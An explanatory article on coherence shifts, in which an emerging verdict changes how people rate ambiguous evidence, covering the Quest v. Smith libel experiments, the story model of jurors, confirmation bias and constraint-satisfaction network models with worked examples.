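# Coherence Shifts: How an Emerging Verdict Changes the Way Ambiguous Evidence Is Read

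## What a coherence shift is

A coherence shift is a change in how a person rates separate pieces of evidence, bringing those ratings closer to agreement with the conclusion the person is reaching. It occurs when the evidence conflicts and each piece can be read in more than one way. For example, a juror in a theft trial hears an eyewitness place the defendant outside the office and a friend of the defendant swear that the two of them were across town. At first the juror half believes both. The eyewitness had met the defendant before but saw him in poor light, and the friend seems honest but may be lying. A few hours later, the juror has learned nothing more about the light or the friend, but is ready to convict and now finds the eyewitness reliable and the alibi weak.

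The juror is a fact-finder, the person or body that decides what happened in a legal case. During those hours the juror acquired a leaning, a provisional preference for one verdict. The leaning grew out of the testimony, as it should, but it also seems to have affected how the juror rated that testimony. Psychologists call this two-way influence between evidence and an emerging conclusion bidirectional reasoning.

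People do something close to this in experiments. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) asked 334 internet volunteers to rate statements about several unrelated stories. In one story, a woman tells her friend who left flowers on the friend's desk, and the volunteers rated how likely it was that she had named the right man. They then worked through some verbal analogies as a distraction before reading a murder case that reused elements of the stories, with a technician now identifying the defendant. About 36% voted to convict. Those who convicted rated the evidence as more incriminating than they had in the isolated stories, and those who acquitted rated it as less incriminating. General beliefs also shifted, though by less, including the belief that people are usually accurate when they identify someone they have seen once or twice before.

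Some change in the ratings is unsurprising, since a technician in a murder case differs from a woman talking about flowers. But both groups had read the same case, and their ratings moved in opposite directions. That doesn't prove that the verdict influenced the ratings, because people who happened to find the technician convincing may then have voted to convict. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) describe a more direct test, in which researchers added DNA evidence against the suspect in an employee theft case. More participants voted guilty, and their ratings of the eyewitness and the alibi also changed, although the DNA result contained no information about the eyewitness's eyesight or the honesty of the alibi.

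### One-way and two-way reasoning

Most formal theories of judgment do not allow for this. They assume a one-way process in which each piece of evidence has a fixed value and the reasoner combines the values to reach a conclusion. Read and colleagues trace this picture to two rules. Under "meaning invariance", a person evaluates each item independently of the others unless some real dependency links them. Under "valuation-integration independence", how a person values an item does not depend on how the person later combines it with the rest. Together, the rules imply that the conclusion cannot affect how a person evaluates the evidence.

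Norman Anderson's information integration theory, for example, typically treats a judgment as a weighted average, J = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the value of item i and wᵢ its weight. Changing an item's value changes J, but the formula includes no effect of J on the items' values.

Bayesian theories share the assumption. They measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Ratios well above 1 support the hypothesis and ratios well below 1 count against it, while evidence with a ratio near 1 provides little information, as Nickerson (1998) explains in *Confirmation Bias*. A Bayesian juror starts with prior odds on guilt and multiplies them by the ratio for each independent item of evidence.

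An example with invented numbers shows how a coherence shift changes this calculation. Suppose the juror starts at even odds. The eyewitness's testimony is four times as probable if the defendant is guilty, a ratio of 4, and the friend's testimony is four times as probable if the defendant is innocent, a ratio of 1/4. Since 4 × 1/4 = 1, the juror should still be at even odds after hearing both. Now suppose the juror starts to lean towards guilt and comes to treat the eyewitness's testimony as having a ratio of 8 and the friend's a ratio of 1/2. The product is now 4, so the odds of guilt are four to one, an 80% chance. The increase from 50% comes entirely from revaluing testimony the juror had already heard.

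Such a shift can decide a court case. The standard of proof is how strong a case must be before a fact-finder may decide for the side that has to prove it. American civil courts usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more probable than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a fact-finder first saw the evidence as evenly balanced but came to see an 80% chance that the claim was true, the shift would win a civil suit and bring a criminal case closer to conviction.

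In the two-way picture, the emerging verdict also changes how strong the evidence seems. As Simon (2004) writes in *A Third View of the Black Box*, premises and facts "both determine conclusions and are affected by them in return". A slight leaning makes the evidence for it seem a little stronger and the evidence against it a little weaker, which strengthens the leaning, and the cycle repeats. Eventually the evidence on one side seems strong and the evidence on the other seems weak. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, attribute this to constraint satisfaction, a process in which linked beliefs adjust to one another until they settle into a stable pattern with little conflict.

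Anderson offered the one-way picture as a description of how people judge. Simon and Read also list it among the norms of good reasoning, as the "norm of directionality", which says that people ought to reason from premises to conclusions and not the reverse. An experiment in which people reason in both directions counts against the description but not against the norm.

### Confirmation bias and selective search

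Coherence shifts overlap with confirmation bias, which Nickerson defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief, expectation or hypothesis the person already has. In the classic experiment, from 1979, Lord and colleagues gave firm supporters and firm opponents of the death penalty two invented studies each, one finding that executions deter crime and the other finding that they don't. The researchers swapped the methods and results between participants, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method. Participants still judged the study that supported their view to be convincing and well done, and the other to be poor. They finished with more extreme views than they started with.

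Those participants began with a conviction, but a coherence shift doesn't require one. The students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments had no stake in the dispute, began close to neutral on its arguments taken together, and split almost evenly over the verdict. Their ratings still shifted, because of a belief they had formed while reading.

Researchers are still discussing how much coherence shifts differ from confirmation bias. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, propose that confirmation bias is a special case of coherence-based reasoning. When new information clashes with a belief, a person can restore agreement by changing the reading of the information, the belief, or both. If the belief is strong enough, only the reading changes. Their example is a doomsday cult that Festinger and colleagues observed in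 the 1950s, whose members reinterpreted the uneventful passing of the appointed day. The proposal seems sensible, but so far it is mostly a set of predictions. Researchers on confirmation bias have often measured how people treat the evidence without checking whether the belief changed too, so nobody knows how often a belief affects the reading of evidence without being affected in return.

Selective search is easier to separate from a coherence shift, because it concerns what people look at. Nickerson describes a task by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Those who guessed "successive even numbers" would test more successive even numbers, hear each time that these fitted, and so never learn that the rule was, say, any three rising numbers. Their mistake was in choosing what to test. In the coherence experiments everyone reads the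 same case, so the two camps can't have reached different views because they saw different facts. Outside the laboratory, a detective who favors one conclusion may well read the file in a biased way and then look only for evidence that supports that conclusion. Simon and Read grant that an emerging conclusion can influence the search, but leave search out of their account.

### From Gestalt psychology to the jury room

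The idea has roots in Gestalt psychology. Members of this early twentieth-century German school held that the mind grasps wholes and that how a part appears depends on the whole it belongs to. Fritz Heider extended this from perception to beliefs and feelings. In his balance theory, set out in 1946 and 1958, a structure is stable when its elements fit together, and a clash between them creates pressure to change something.

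Heider reported a small study by a researcher named Esch that shows the pressure at work. Bob thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob then reads some poems, likes them so much that he tracks down the author to shake his hand, and finds that the author is Jim. What does Bob do? Of the people Esch asked, 46% expected Bob to think better of Jim and 29% expected him to decide that the poems were lousy. Most of the others found another way out, for instance that Bob would doubt whether Jim had written them. Hardly anyone left Bob with a fool who writes good poetry. The 29% were in effect predicting a coherence shift, since not a word of the poems had changed. (Esch asked what Bob would do, of course, and not what the respondents would do themselves.)

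Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance became the most famous of the consistency theories. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs, and people reduce it by changing a belief. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, recount how the theory's success narrowed the field. Experimenters induced people to tell lies or eat grasshoppers, and found that these people came to believe the lie or like the taste. Robert Abelson, a consistency theorist, complained in 1983 that the theory now explained how people "recover from experimentally engineered major embarrassments".

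Timing is the bigger obstacle to applying dissonance theory to the juror with two doubtful witnesses. Festinger held that dissonance arises only after a person has decided, and that people weigh the alternatives impartially until then. His theory therefore doesn't allow for a leaning that changes how the juror reads the evidence before reaching a verdict. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had already objected in 1957 that the most interesting part of thinking comes before the decision.

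The consistency theories also had a technical weakness, which was that they dealt with two or three elements at a time and offered no method for finding the most consistent arrangement of a large set. In 1968 Milton Rosenberg pictured such a set as metal disks on a floor, tied together with strings so that lifting one pulls up others. Work on the theories had largely stopped by the early 1970s. It revived in the 1990s, when psychologists borrowed computer models of networks that could calculate the most consistent arrangement.

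Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed a related idea by studying jurors. In their story model, jurors build a story of what happened rather than adding up the items of evidence. They fill the story's gaps with guesses about motives and plans, learn the verdict categories from the judge, and look for the category that fits the story best. If the accepted story fails to establish some element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit. According to Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, an acceptable story needs coverage, which is how much of the evidence it accounts for, and coherence, which for them means that the story is consistent, plausible and complete. A juror's confidence also depends on uniqueness, because a second good story weakens belief in the first.

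The Simpson murder trial shows how much the meaning of a piece of evidence can depend on the story around it. The prosecution treated blood on a pair of socks as a trace the killer had left. In one defence story a detective had planted it, and in another the police laboratory had mishandled and contaminated the samples. A juror can hardly judge how strongly the blood points to guilt without some idea of which story is true.

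Pennington and Hastie's early interviews showed that jurors with different verdicts told different stories, but those jurors may have decided first and made up their stories afterwards. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), they tested this possibility with 130 students acting as mock jurors in a simulated case. All the students heard the same hundred sentences of evidence from a murder trial, fifty for each side. Pennington and Hastie varied whether each side's sentences followed the order of the events or the jumbled order in which witnesses had given them.

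| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Order of witnesses | 78% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of witnesses | 63% |
| Order of events | Order of events | 59% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of events | 31% |

The ease of building a story changes verdicts, so stories do more than justify a verdict after the fact. The students' ratings of how strong each side's case was also depended on how the *other* side's evidence was arranged, which counts against the view that evidence has a fixed value. However, Kuhn, Weinstock and Flaton, in *How Well Do Jurors Reason* (1994), found that people ranged from those who picked out evidence for one story and were very certain of it to those who compared several stories against the evidence.

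Holyoak and Simon asked people to rate the same points before they learned about a libel suit and again afterwards, which Pennington and Hastie had not done. The ratings moved towards people's eventual verdicts, and most of this shift happened before anyone had asked them for a final decision.

That result raised most of the questions researchers have pursued since. One is whether the shift is driven by discomfort, a wish for a particular outcome, or just the way linked beliefs adjust to fit one another. Another is when the shift counts as a mistake. If DNA makes it likelier that the defendant is the thief, it also makes it likelier that the eyewitness picked the right man, and a juror who thinks so has reasoned well. Researchers have also asked whether a strict standard of proof can still protect a defendant if the juror's own reading of the evidence has already strengthened the case, whether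 judges and police officers shift as students do, and whether it helps to change the order of the evidence or make people argue the opposite side. The most recent question is whether something similar happens to the people and AI models who judge long arguments written by an AI system.

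## The libel-case experiments that measured the shift

Holyoak and Simon built their experiments around a fictional lawsuit designed to be hard to decide. Quest, a software company, is in financial trouble when Jack Smith, one of its shareholders, posts a message about it on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The message ends, "The company is a sham. The situation is hopeless!" Within days Quest's share price falls 35% and its creditors demand their money. Two weeks later the company files for bankruptcy, and it then sues Smith for libel. By this time it has come out that Quest had been secretly developing a promising new line of software and was a month away from launching it.

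Each side makes six arguments, which pair off into six points of dispute:

| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded. | The message was well founded. |
| Cause | The message brought the company down. | Mismanagement brought the company down. |
| Motive | Smith acted out of vindictiveness. | Smith wanted to protect other investors. |
| Regulation | Smith broke a company rule that investors must warn the managers before doing anything likely to cause serious harm. | Smith complied with the rule. |
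| Speech | The law should regulate communication over the internet. | Society needs an internet open to the free exchange of views. |
| Analogy | A bulletin board is like a newspaper, and newspapers can commit libel. | A bulletin board is like a telephone system, and messages sent by telephone are not libel. |

### Rating the same arguments twice

Before reading about the lawsuit, the participants, all undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, read a set of short vignettes, which the experimenters presented as unrelated questions about business, law and public policy. In the vignette for Truth, a software company has quarrelling managers and falling sales, and an observer believes its situation is hopeless. The students rated how far they agreed that this belief was well founded, from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For Analogy, they read a definition of a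 newspaper and rated whether the law should treat bulletin-board messages like newspaper items. They answered a separate question of the same kind about telephone messages. None of the vignettes mentioned Quest, Smith or a libel suit.

After three to five minutes on an unrelated reasoning problem, the students received the case. They were told to play a federal appeals judge, use common sense, and find for one side or the other. They gave a verdict, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then rated the arguments again, this time as claims about Quest and Smith.

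To compare the two sets of ratings, Holyoak and Simon turned them into a score for agreement with Quest. They reversed the sign of any rating on a statement that favoured Smith and averaged the ratings for each point. For example, a student who rates the newspaper comparison 2 and the telephone comparison 1 scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on Analogy, which is almost neutral. If the student later rates them 4 and −3, the score rises to (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, strongly for Quest. The average over all six points gives an overall score, also between −5 and 5.

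In the first experiment, 24 students followed this procedure. Another 30 had an extra step, meant to show when the ratings change. They were told that a respected colleague, Judge Brown, was about to rule on a very similar case and that contradicting him would be embarrassing, so they should study the arguments but hold off deciding. While they waited, they stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. Then they heard that Judge Brown had fallen ill and that they would have to decide alone. They gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

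### How far the ratings moved

Six of those 30 students gave a verdict that contradicted their earlier leaning, and Holyoak and Simon left them out of the main analysis. The remaining 48 split 26 to 22 in favour of Quest. Three quarters of them chose one of the top two confidence ratings, although the group was nearly evenly divided.

Before reading the case, the students who would later decide for Quest had an average score of 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap between the groups grew from about half a point to about three points. Individual students' ratings shifted less, by an average of a little over one step per point of dispute on an eleven-step scale.

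Most of the shift came early. Among the students who waited for Judge Brown, there was no statistically significant difference between their scores when they gave their preliminary leaning and their final scores. Their confidence still rose from 3.36 to 3.91 over that period, although they had received no new evidence.

The averages could have shifted even if each student had changed their mind on only one point, with one won over by the free-speech argument, for example, and another by the evidence of mismanagement. To check, Holyoak and Simon looked at correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when people who score high on one measure also tend to score high on another. The six points and the verdict make 21 pairs. Only 2 of the 21 correlations were significantly positive before the case, but 20 were afterwards, meaning that students who favoured Quest on one point now tended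 to favour it on the others too.

Ratings of the two analogies changed the most. At first both camps mildly agreed with both, and people who liked the newspaper comparison were, if anything, slightly more likely to like the telephone comparison too. After the verdict the two ratings correlated at −.65, and each camp rejected the other side's analogy.

Only one of the ten ratings in the vignettes predicted the verdict. Students who later sided with Quest tended to agree that the law should regulate the internet (average rating 1.96), while those who later sided with Smith tended to disagree (−1.09). Both groups equally favored keeping the internet open to free exchange. Holyoak and Simon suggest that for some students, the opinion about regulation started the rest of the shift.

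The second experiment put a week between the vignettes and the case to test whether the shift depended on doing both in one sitting. It was a small study, with 19 students, a shortened case and a classmate as the experimenter. The two camps began at almost the same score (−0.34 and −0.30) and ended at 0.94 and −1.03. Another week later, the students tried to recall their original ratings. Smith's supporters remembered having been much more favourable to Smith than they had been, with a recalled average of −1.32, but Quest's supporters remembered their starting point almost exactly. The difference between the camps' recollections fell just short of significance. In the third experiment, with more students and a delay of about half an hour, both camps misremembered their earlier views as closer to their current ones, and the effect was significant, so people may not be able to report accurately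 that their ratings have shifted.

### Changing what students knew about Smith

In the first two experiments, the students reached their own verdicts, so it was unclear whether the verdict shaped their views of the arguments or the other way around. In the third, Holyoak and Simon intervened by assigning 64 students to read one of two versions of the case. In one, Smith was an honest watchdog whom people compared to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In the other, he had three convictions for ruining companies to buy their assets cheaply.

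Smith's past is obviously relevant to his motive but has no obvious bearing on whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Still, if evidence about motive makes people lean toward a verdict, and that leaning changes how they rate everything connected with the verdict, their ratings of the analogy should shift too. As Simon and Read later put it, beliefs can come to "go together" merely because they support the same conclusion in the task at hand.

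The manipulation had a large effect on the verdict, with 78% deciding for Quest when Smith was a crook and 28% when he was a watchdog. Average scores on the remaining five points also diverged, rising from −0.27 to 0.93 among students who read about the crook and falling from 0.01 to −0.71 among those who read about the watchdog.

After the verdict, ratings of Truth, Cause and Regulation each differed significantly between the groups, but ratings of Analogy and Speech did not. If Smith's past had no effect on those two, chance would still produce differences as large as the observed ones about 12% of the time for Analogy and 28% of the time for Speech. A shift on these two points would have been the most telling, because Smith's past is relevant to the other three. The crooked Smith's earlier messages had made share prices plunge and creditors panic, which is evidence that his message did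 the same to Quest. For the same reason, he could hardly claim that he hadn't expected any harm, as the company rule required. He had also discovered that Quest was developing new products, so he had reason to know that its situation wasn't hopeless, while the honest Smith had discovered only that it was failing to upgrade its old ones. Even someone who reasoned only from the evidence to the verdict would therefore rate Truth, Cause and Regulation differently in the two versions.

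Holyoak and Simon anticipated part of this objection. They compared two accounts using structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed set of causal links reproduces the correlations in the data. In their own account, Smith's history affected Motive, Motive affected the verdict, and the verdict affected everything else. In the rival account, the history affected several arguments directly, by making Smith more or less credible. Their account fitted better, but it fitted well only after they had added a link between Cause and Truth, and 64 students is a small sample for choosing between models with eleven variables. The non-significant result for Analogy and Speech also seems to be weak evidence that they did not shift, because the manipulation changed only about half of the verdicts, which would dilute any effect that had to pass through the verdict.

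The same students then judged a second dispute, over the bonus that a bulletin-board company called Infoscience owed its employees. The contract tied the bonus to what similar local firms paid, and one side compared Infoscience to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Holyoak and Simon varied which side used which comparison, so that general sympathy for companies or workers could not explain the result. Among students who had decided for Quest, 72% found for the side with the newspaper comparison, against 44% of those who had decided for Smith, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ratings did show some carry-over. Students who preferred the newspaper analogy in the libel case tended to prefer it again, though they may simply have been sticking to their opinion. More surprisingly, students who had read about the crooked Smith gave somewhat different answers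 on whether Infoscience owed its profits to its staff or to a new computer system. The estimated effect along the whole chain from the description of Smith to these answers was .04, on a scale where 1 would be a one-for-one change. It was barely significant and would need to be replicated before anyone could rely on it.

### Shifts without a request to decide

Holyoak and Simon had concluded that the shift precedes the decision. But asking students for a "preliminary leaning" arguably asks them for a decision, and the students may then have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written down. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) tested this possibility using the same lawsuit.

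In the first experiment, half of the 50 students stated a leaning before rating the arguments, and the other half stated one afterwards, on a separate page. The order made no difference to the shift. The students still knew that they would have to decide the case later, so the researchers removed the judge from the instructions for the second experiment. They told 125 students that the study was about memory and asked them to try to remember the main ideas of the arguments. The students learned that they would decide the case only after they had rated the arguments and reported any leaning.

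A third experiment, with 166 students, compared three reasons for reading. Some students expected to decide the case as judges, others expected to get more information about it from another student, and the rest expected to explain the arguments to someone else. All three groups shifted by about the same amount.

The table shows the gap in average score between students who finally decided for Quest and those who finally decided for Smith. It leaves out the few students whose verdict contradicted their leaning.

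| Reason for reading the case | Students analysed | Gap before the case | Gap before the verdict | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To decide as a judge, after a delay | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| To memorise the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| To decide, to receive more information, or to explain the arguments | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In each experiment, roughly three quarters or more of the widening had already happened by the time the students first rated the arguments in the case, before they gave a verdict.

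Simon and colleagues also reported how well the ratings hung together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

If the items are unrelated, r̄ and alpha are both zero. If everybody's answers to one item perfectly predict their answers to the rest, alpha is 1. Alpha is negative when the items tend to correlate negatively. Before the case, alpha was −.25, .08 and .12 in the three experiments, so knowing a student's opinion on one point was almost no help in predicting their opinions on the others. In the ratings before the verdict, alpha had reached .74, .70 and .77, and after the verdict it was .80 in all three. With six or seven items, an alpha of .80 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly .4. That is a clear pattern, but many students could still have decided for Quest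 while thinking Smith was right about something.

Another 25 students rated the vignettes twice and never saw the lawsuit. Their ratings did not become more coherent, so repetition alone doesn't produce the effect.

Some of the students who were memorising the case may have privately decided on a verdict, because it is hard to read about a quarrel for ten minutes without taking sides. But the experiments show that the shift doesn't need a stated decision or a duty to make one. Simon and colleagues propose that it comes simply from understanding the material, since people who read a confusing text try to make sense of it. They also warn against extending their conclusions to simple preferences or to cases where the evidence clearly favours one side.

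Later work suggests that simple preferences can also shift during a choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people online rate pictures of snack foods one at a time, choose between pairs, and then rate them singly again. Some participants also rated the two snacks side by side while choosing. The gap between the two ratings had already widened by then, and it partly closed when people rated the snacks singly afterwards. The measured size of a shift therefore depends on when people give their ratings. In the libel experiments, participants gave their last ratings right after the verdict, when the shift may have been near its largest.

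### Weak points of the method

The six libel experiments, three in 1999 and three in 2001, had similar results. Every participant was a student at the same university, and nearly all read some version of Quest v. Smith. The first two samples were small, though the 2001 experiments partly make up for that.

The same pattern has appeared outside the libel case. Read and colleagues found it with a murder case and volunteers from the internet. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found it with a choice between two job offers, where people's ratings rose for features of the job they chose and fell for features of the one they rejected. In preliminary results presented in 2026, Scharf, Forst and colleagues, in *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, had people choose between holiday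 destinations using forecasts from several weather apps, and rate the apps before and after each choice. Trust in an app shifted only if its forecast favoured one destination over the other, as one would expect if the shift comes from the choice and not from rating the apps twice.

Excluding the students who switched sides affects some results more than others. In the 2001 experiments they were about 5% of the sample, too few to have changed the results much. In 1999 they were 6 of the 30 students whose ratings showed when the shift occurs. Excluding them guarantees that everyone's early leaning matches the final verdict, which makes the early ratings look better at predicting it. The three who switched from Smith to Quest changed their ratings to match. The three who switched from Quest to Smith decided against the side whose arguments they rated more highly. Three people are too few to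 prove much, but it seems that people can reach a verdict that conflicts with their ratings.

The vignettes are a bigger problem. Holyoak and Simon describe the questions before and after the case as having the same form and wording, but some of them differ. The vignette for Truth, for example, left out the secret new product. This should affect both camps alike, so it can't easily explain why they moved apart. The change to Analogy is more serious. Before the case, students rated whether the law should treat bulletin-board messages like newspaper items. Afterwards, the statement added that such messages "can give rise to a claim of libel", and the statement about telephones added that they cannot. A student can consistently agree with both of the original statements but not with both of the later ones, and rating the later ones comes close to giving a verdict. These additions probably explain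 some of the reversal between the two analogies.

The camps also differed significantly from the beginning in the first two experiments of 2001, and nearly so in the first of 1999, so part of the final disagreement was prior opinion. But prior opinion cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the gap roughly tripled or more in each case. In the last experiment of 2001, it grew from an insignificant 0.32 to 2.50.

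A more general objection comes from research on consumer choice, where psychologists had long used a similar procedure. People rate some products, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again, this time giving the chosen product the higher rating. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change, because the choice can reveal a preference that the first ratings missed. Suppose I have always liked the blue kettle a little more than the red one, but I carelessly rated them equally at first. I choose the blue kettle because I like it more, and I will probably rate it higher the second time because I'm unlikely to make the same mistake twice.

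Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the mathematical proof behind this argument is incorrect as stated, although the result holds in some cases. Lee and Holyoak note that simulations produce the artefact when the first ratings are close enough together, so the worry was reasonable. But *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled the experiments that avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences, so the artefact doesn't explain the whole effect.

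Careless first ratings are less of a problem in the libel experiments, because students weren't selected for having rated the two sides equally. Random errors would blur the difference between the camps equally before and after the case. But sorting students by their verdict raises the same problem here as in the murder case that Read and colleagues used. A student who finds Smith's free-speech argument better than expected, and therefore decides for Smith, will also have moved "towards the verdict" by ordinary one-way reasoning. Comparison with the 25 students who never saw the case can't rule this out, because they had no new arguments to react to.

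The correlations are better evidence. The students' ratings of the arguments became correlated with one another, whereas if students had reconsidered each argument separately, the ratings would have become correlated only with the verdict. Some of this may again be good reasoning, because the factual claims in the lawsuit all concern the same man and the same company, while each vignette had its own. If Smith's message was accurate, for example, bad management is more likely to have ruined Quest. It is much harder to justify a link between what ruined Quest (Cause) and whether the law should regulate the internet (Speech), yet the correlation between them went from −.09 to .34 in the first experiment and from .05 to .38 in the third. The Speech statements were worded identically both times, so the problem with Analogy doesn't arise. A general liking or distrust of Smith could have affected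 all the ratings, but that would also be a case of an overall impression changing how people rate the separate arguments.

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by assigning people a side at random. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2013) randomly assigned participants the role of prosecutor or defence counsel. Participants remained biased towards their side even after leaving the role, when they could earn a substantial sum by accurately predicting the court's ruling. The results pointed to coherence shifts as the source of the bias. Experiments of this kind show that a conclusion can change how people see the evidence, but they don't show that a judge's own leaning does so to the same extent, because an advocate has a reason to favour one side that a judge does not.

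In *What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks*, Engel and Rahal (2020) used a case in which a speeding driver brakes to save a cat, loses control and hits an oil tank that its owner had built above ground. They analysed data from 111 students in Bonn, who handled the case as either the owner's lawyer or a judge and rated the weight of eight considerations before and after. The lawyers shifted on five of the eight, always in their client's favour. The 46 judges who awarded less than full compensation shifted on only two. They gave more weight to the tank's position, which fits their ruling, and less to the driver's wish to save the cat, which does not fit it. The other groups also came to give the driver's wish less weight. For people without an assigned side, the shift was much less consistent than in the libel case.

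Engel and Rahal also recorded where the students looked while deciding. How often a student looked at each consideration predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the student would award or request full compensation, almost as well as the student's later ratings did. But how often students looked at the considerations was essentially uncorrelated with the changes in their ratings. Engel and Rahal conclude that reaching a decision and presenting it are separate mental activities, and that the shift in ratings is part of presenting it.

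If Engel and Rahal are right, researchers who use before-and-after ratings have been measuring how people justify a decision rather than how they make one. The evidence is suggestive at best. People may look at an argument for a long time because it convinces them or because they are looking for flaws in it, so looking times need not track changes in weight. Engel and Rahal also collected their second ratings after the decision, when students had something to justify. But ratings also shifted among the students memorising Quest v. Smith, who had announced no decision and expected to make none.

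## How a network of linked beliefs produces the shift

The students who memorised Quest v. Smith had no decision to justify, yet their ratings shifted. Constraint satisfaction can explain this without a decision or a motive, because it requires only a set of linked beliefs that adjust to one another. Psychologists have built computer models of this process, using arithmetic simple enough to check with a calculator.

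The basic rule comes from a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. Simon and Read illustrate it with a word made of three smudged letters. The first and third could each be a B or a D, and the middle one could be an E or an F. Of the eight possible combinations, "bed" is the only common English word. The letters therefore suggest "bed", and recognising that word leads the reader to see them as a B, an E and a D.

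### Nodes, links and settling

In these models, each belief or possible conclusion is a node with an activation between −1 and 1, which represents how strongly the person accepts or rejects it. Weighted links connect the nodes. The weight is positive between nodes that are consistent with each other, such as a piece of evidence and the verdict it supports, and negative between nodes that conflict, such as "guilty" and "not guilty". Every link works in both directions, so a verdict affects its evidence just as the evidence affects the verdict. Some nodes also receive constant outside support, which represents what the person already thought about that item.

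The computer updates the nodes in repeated cycles. It first works out each node's net input:

net input = Σ (link weight × neighbour's activation) + outside support

It then calculates the new activation:

- If the net input is positive: new = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old)
- If the net input is negative: new = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (old + 1)

Decay pulls every activation back towards zero. The factors (1 − old) and (old + 1) shrink as an activation approaches 1 and −1 respectively, which keeps it between those limits. The cycles continue until the network settles, meaning that the activations stop changing. The link weights stay the same throughout.

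Suppose two verdicts, A and B, are connected by a link of −0.2, and each has a link of 0.1 to its own piece of evidence. The evidence for A has slightly more outside support (0.06) than the evidence for B (0.05). Decay is 0.05.

Without the verdicts, the activation *a* of the evidence for A rises by .06 × (1 − *a*) and falls by .05 × *a* in each cycle. It settles when the two amounts are equal, at *a* = .06 / (.06 + .05), or about .55. The evidence for B settles at .05 / (.05 + .05) = .50. These values correspond to the ratings people give before they see the case. The table shows what happens when all four nodes start at zero and the links are in place.

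| Cycles completed | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Verdict A | Verdict B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .40 | .34 | .12 | .08 |
| 20 | .56 | .48 | .28 | .07 |
| 30 | .64 | .48 | .49 | −.15 |
| 40 | .70 | .36 | .70 | −.50 |
| Settled | .74 | −.38 | .82 | −.80 |

At first, the activations of both verdicts rise because each has some supporting evidence. But A's is slightly higher, so A inhibits B more than B inhibits A. B's activation peaks at about .09 and turns negative on the 25th cycle. From then on, B's rejection supports A, because a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight is positive. In the settled network, A's net input is 0.1 × .74 + (−0.2) × (−.80), or about .23, and about two thirds of that comes from B's rejection.

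The evidence for B turns negative much later, around the 55th cycle. Its outside support is still .05, but its link to the rejected verdict now contributes 0.1 × (−.80) = −.08, so its net input is −.03. The two pieces of evidence were about .05 apart when they stood alone and are now 1.12 apart. Evidence with outside support above roughly .08 would have stayed positive despite a link to a rejected verdict. This fits Simon and Read's expectation that firmly held beliefs shift less than weak ones.

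The same network can also settle the other way. If verdict B starts at .5 instead of zero, B wins, with its evidence at about .73 and the evidence for A at −.28. Simon and Read measure how well a settled network hangs together with a formula adapted from the physicist John Hopfield:

coherence = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here *w* is the weight of the link between two nodes and *a* is each node's activation. The double sum is halved because it counts each link twice. If we treat outside support as a link to a node with activation fixed at 1, coherence is about .06 when the evidence stands alone, .25 when A wins and .23 when B wins. The wrong verdict can therefore be almost as coherent as the right one.

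### ECHO, Co3 and parallel constraint satisfaction

Researchers have used networks of this kind for rather different purposes:

| Model | Nodes | Links | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Hypotheses and the evidence they explain | Explanation, contradiction and analogy | Which hypotheses win acceptance |
| Co3 | Arguments and verdicts | Support, conflict and analogy | The verdict and the direction in which ratings of the arguments shift |
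| Parallel constraint satisfaction (PCS) | Options and the cues that help people choose between them | Which option each cue favours, and how far the person trusts the cue | The choice, the time it takes, confidence in it, and later trust in each cue |

The philosopher Paul Thagard published ECHO in 1989. He explains in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* that philosophers of science disagree over whether scientists choose theories by how probable they are or by how well they explain things, and ECHO implements the second view. It favours hypotheses that explain more evidence with fewer assumptions, or that resemble explanations already accepted elsewhere. Thagard applied it to the dispute between Lavoisier's oxygen theory and the older phlogiston theory, to Darwin's case against creationism, and to legal reasoning.

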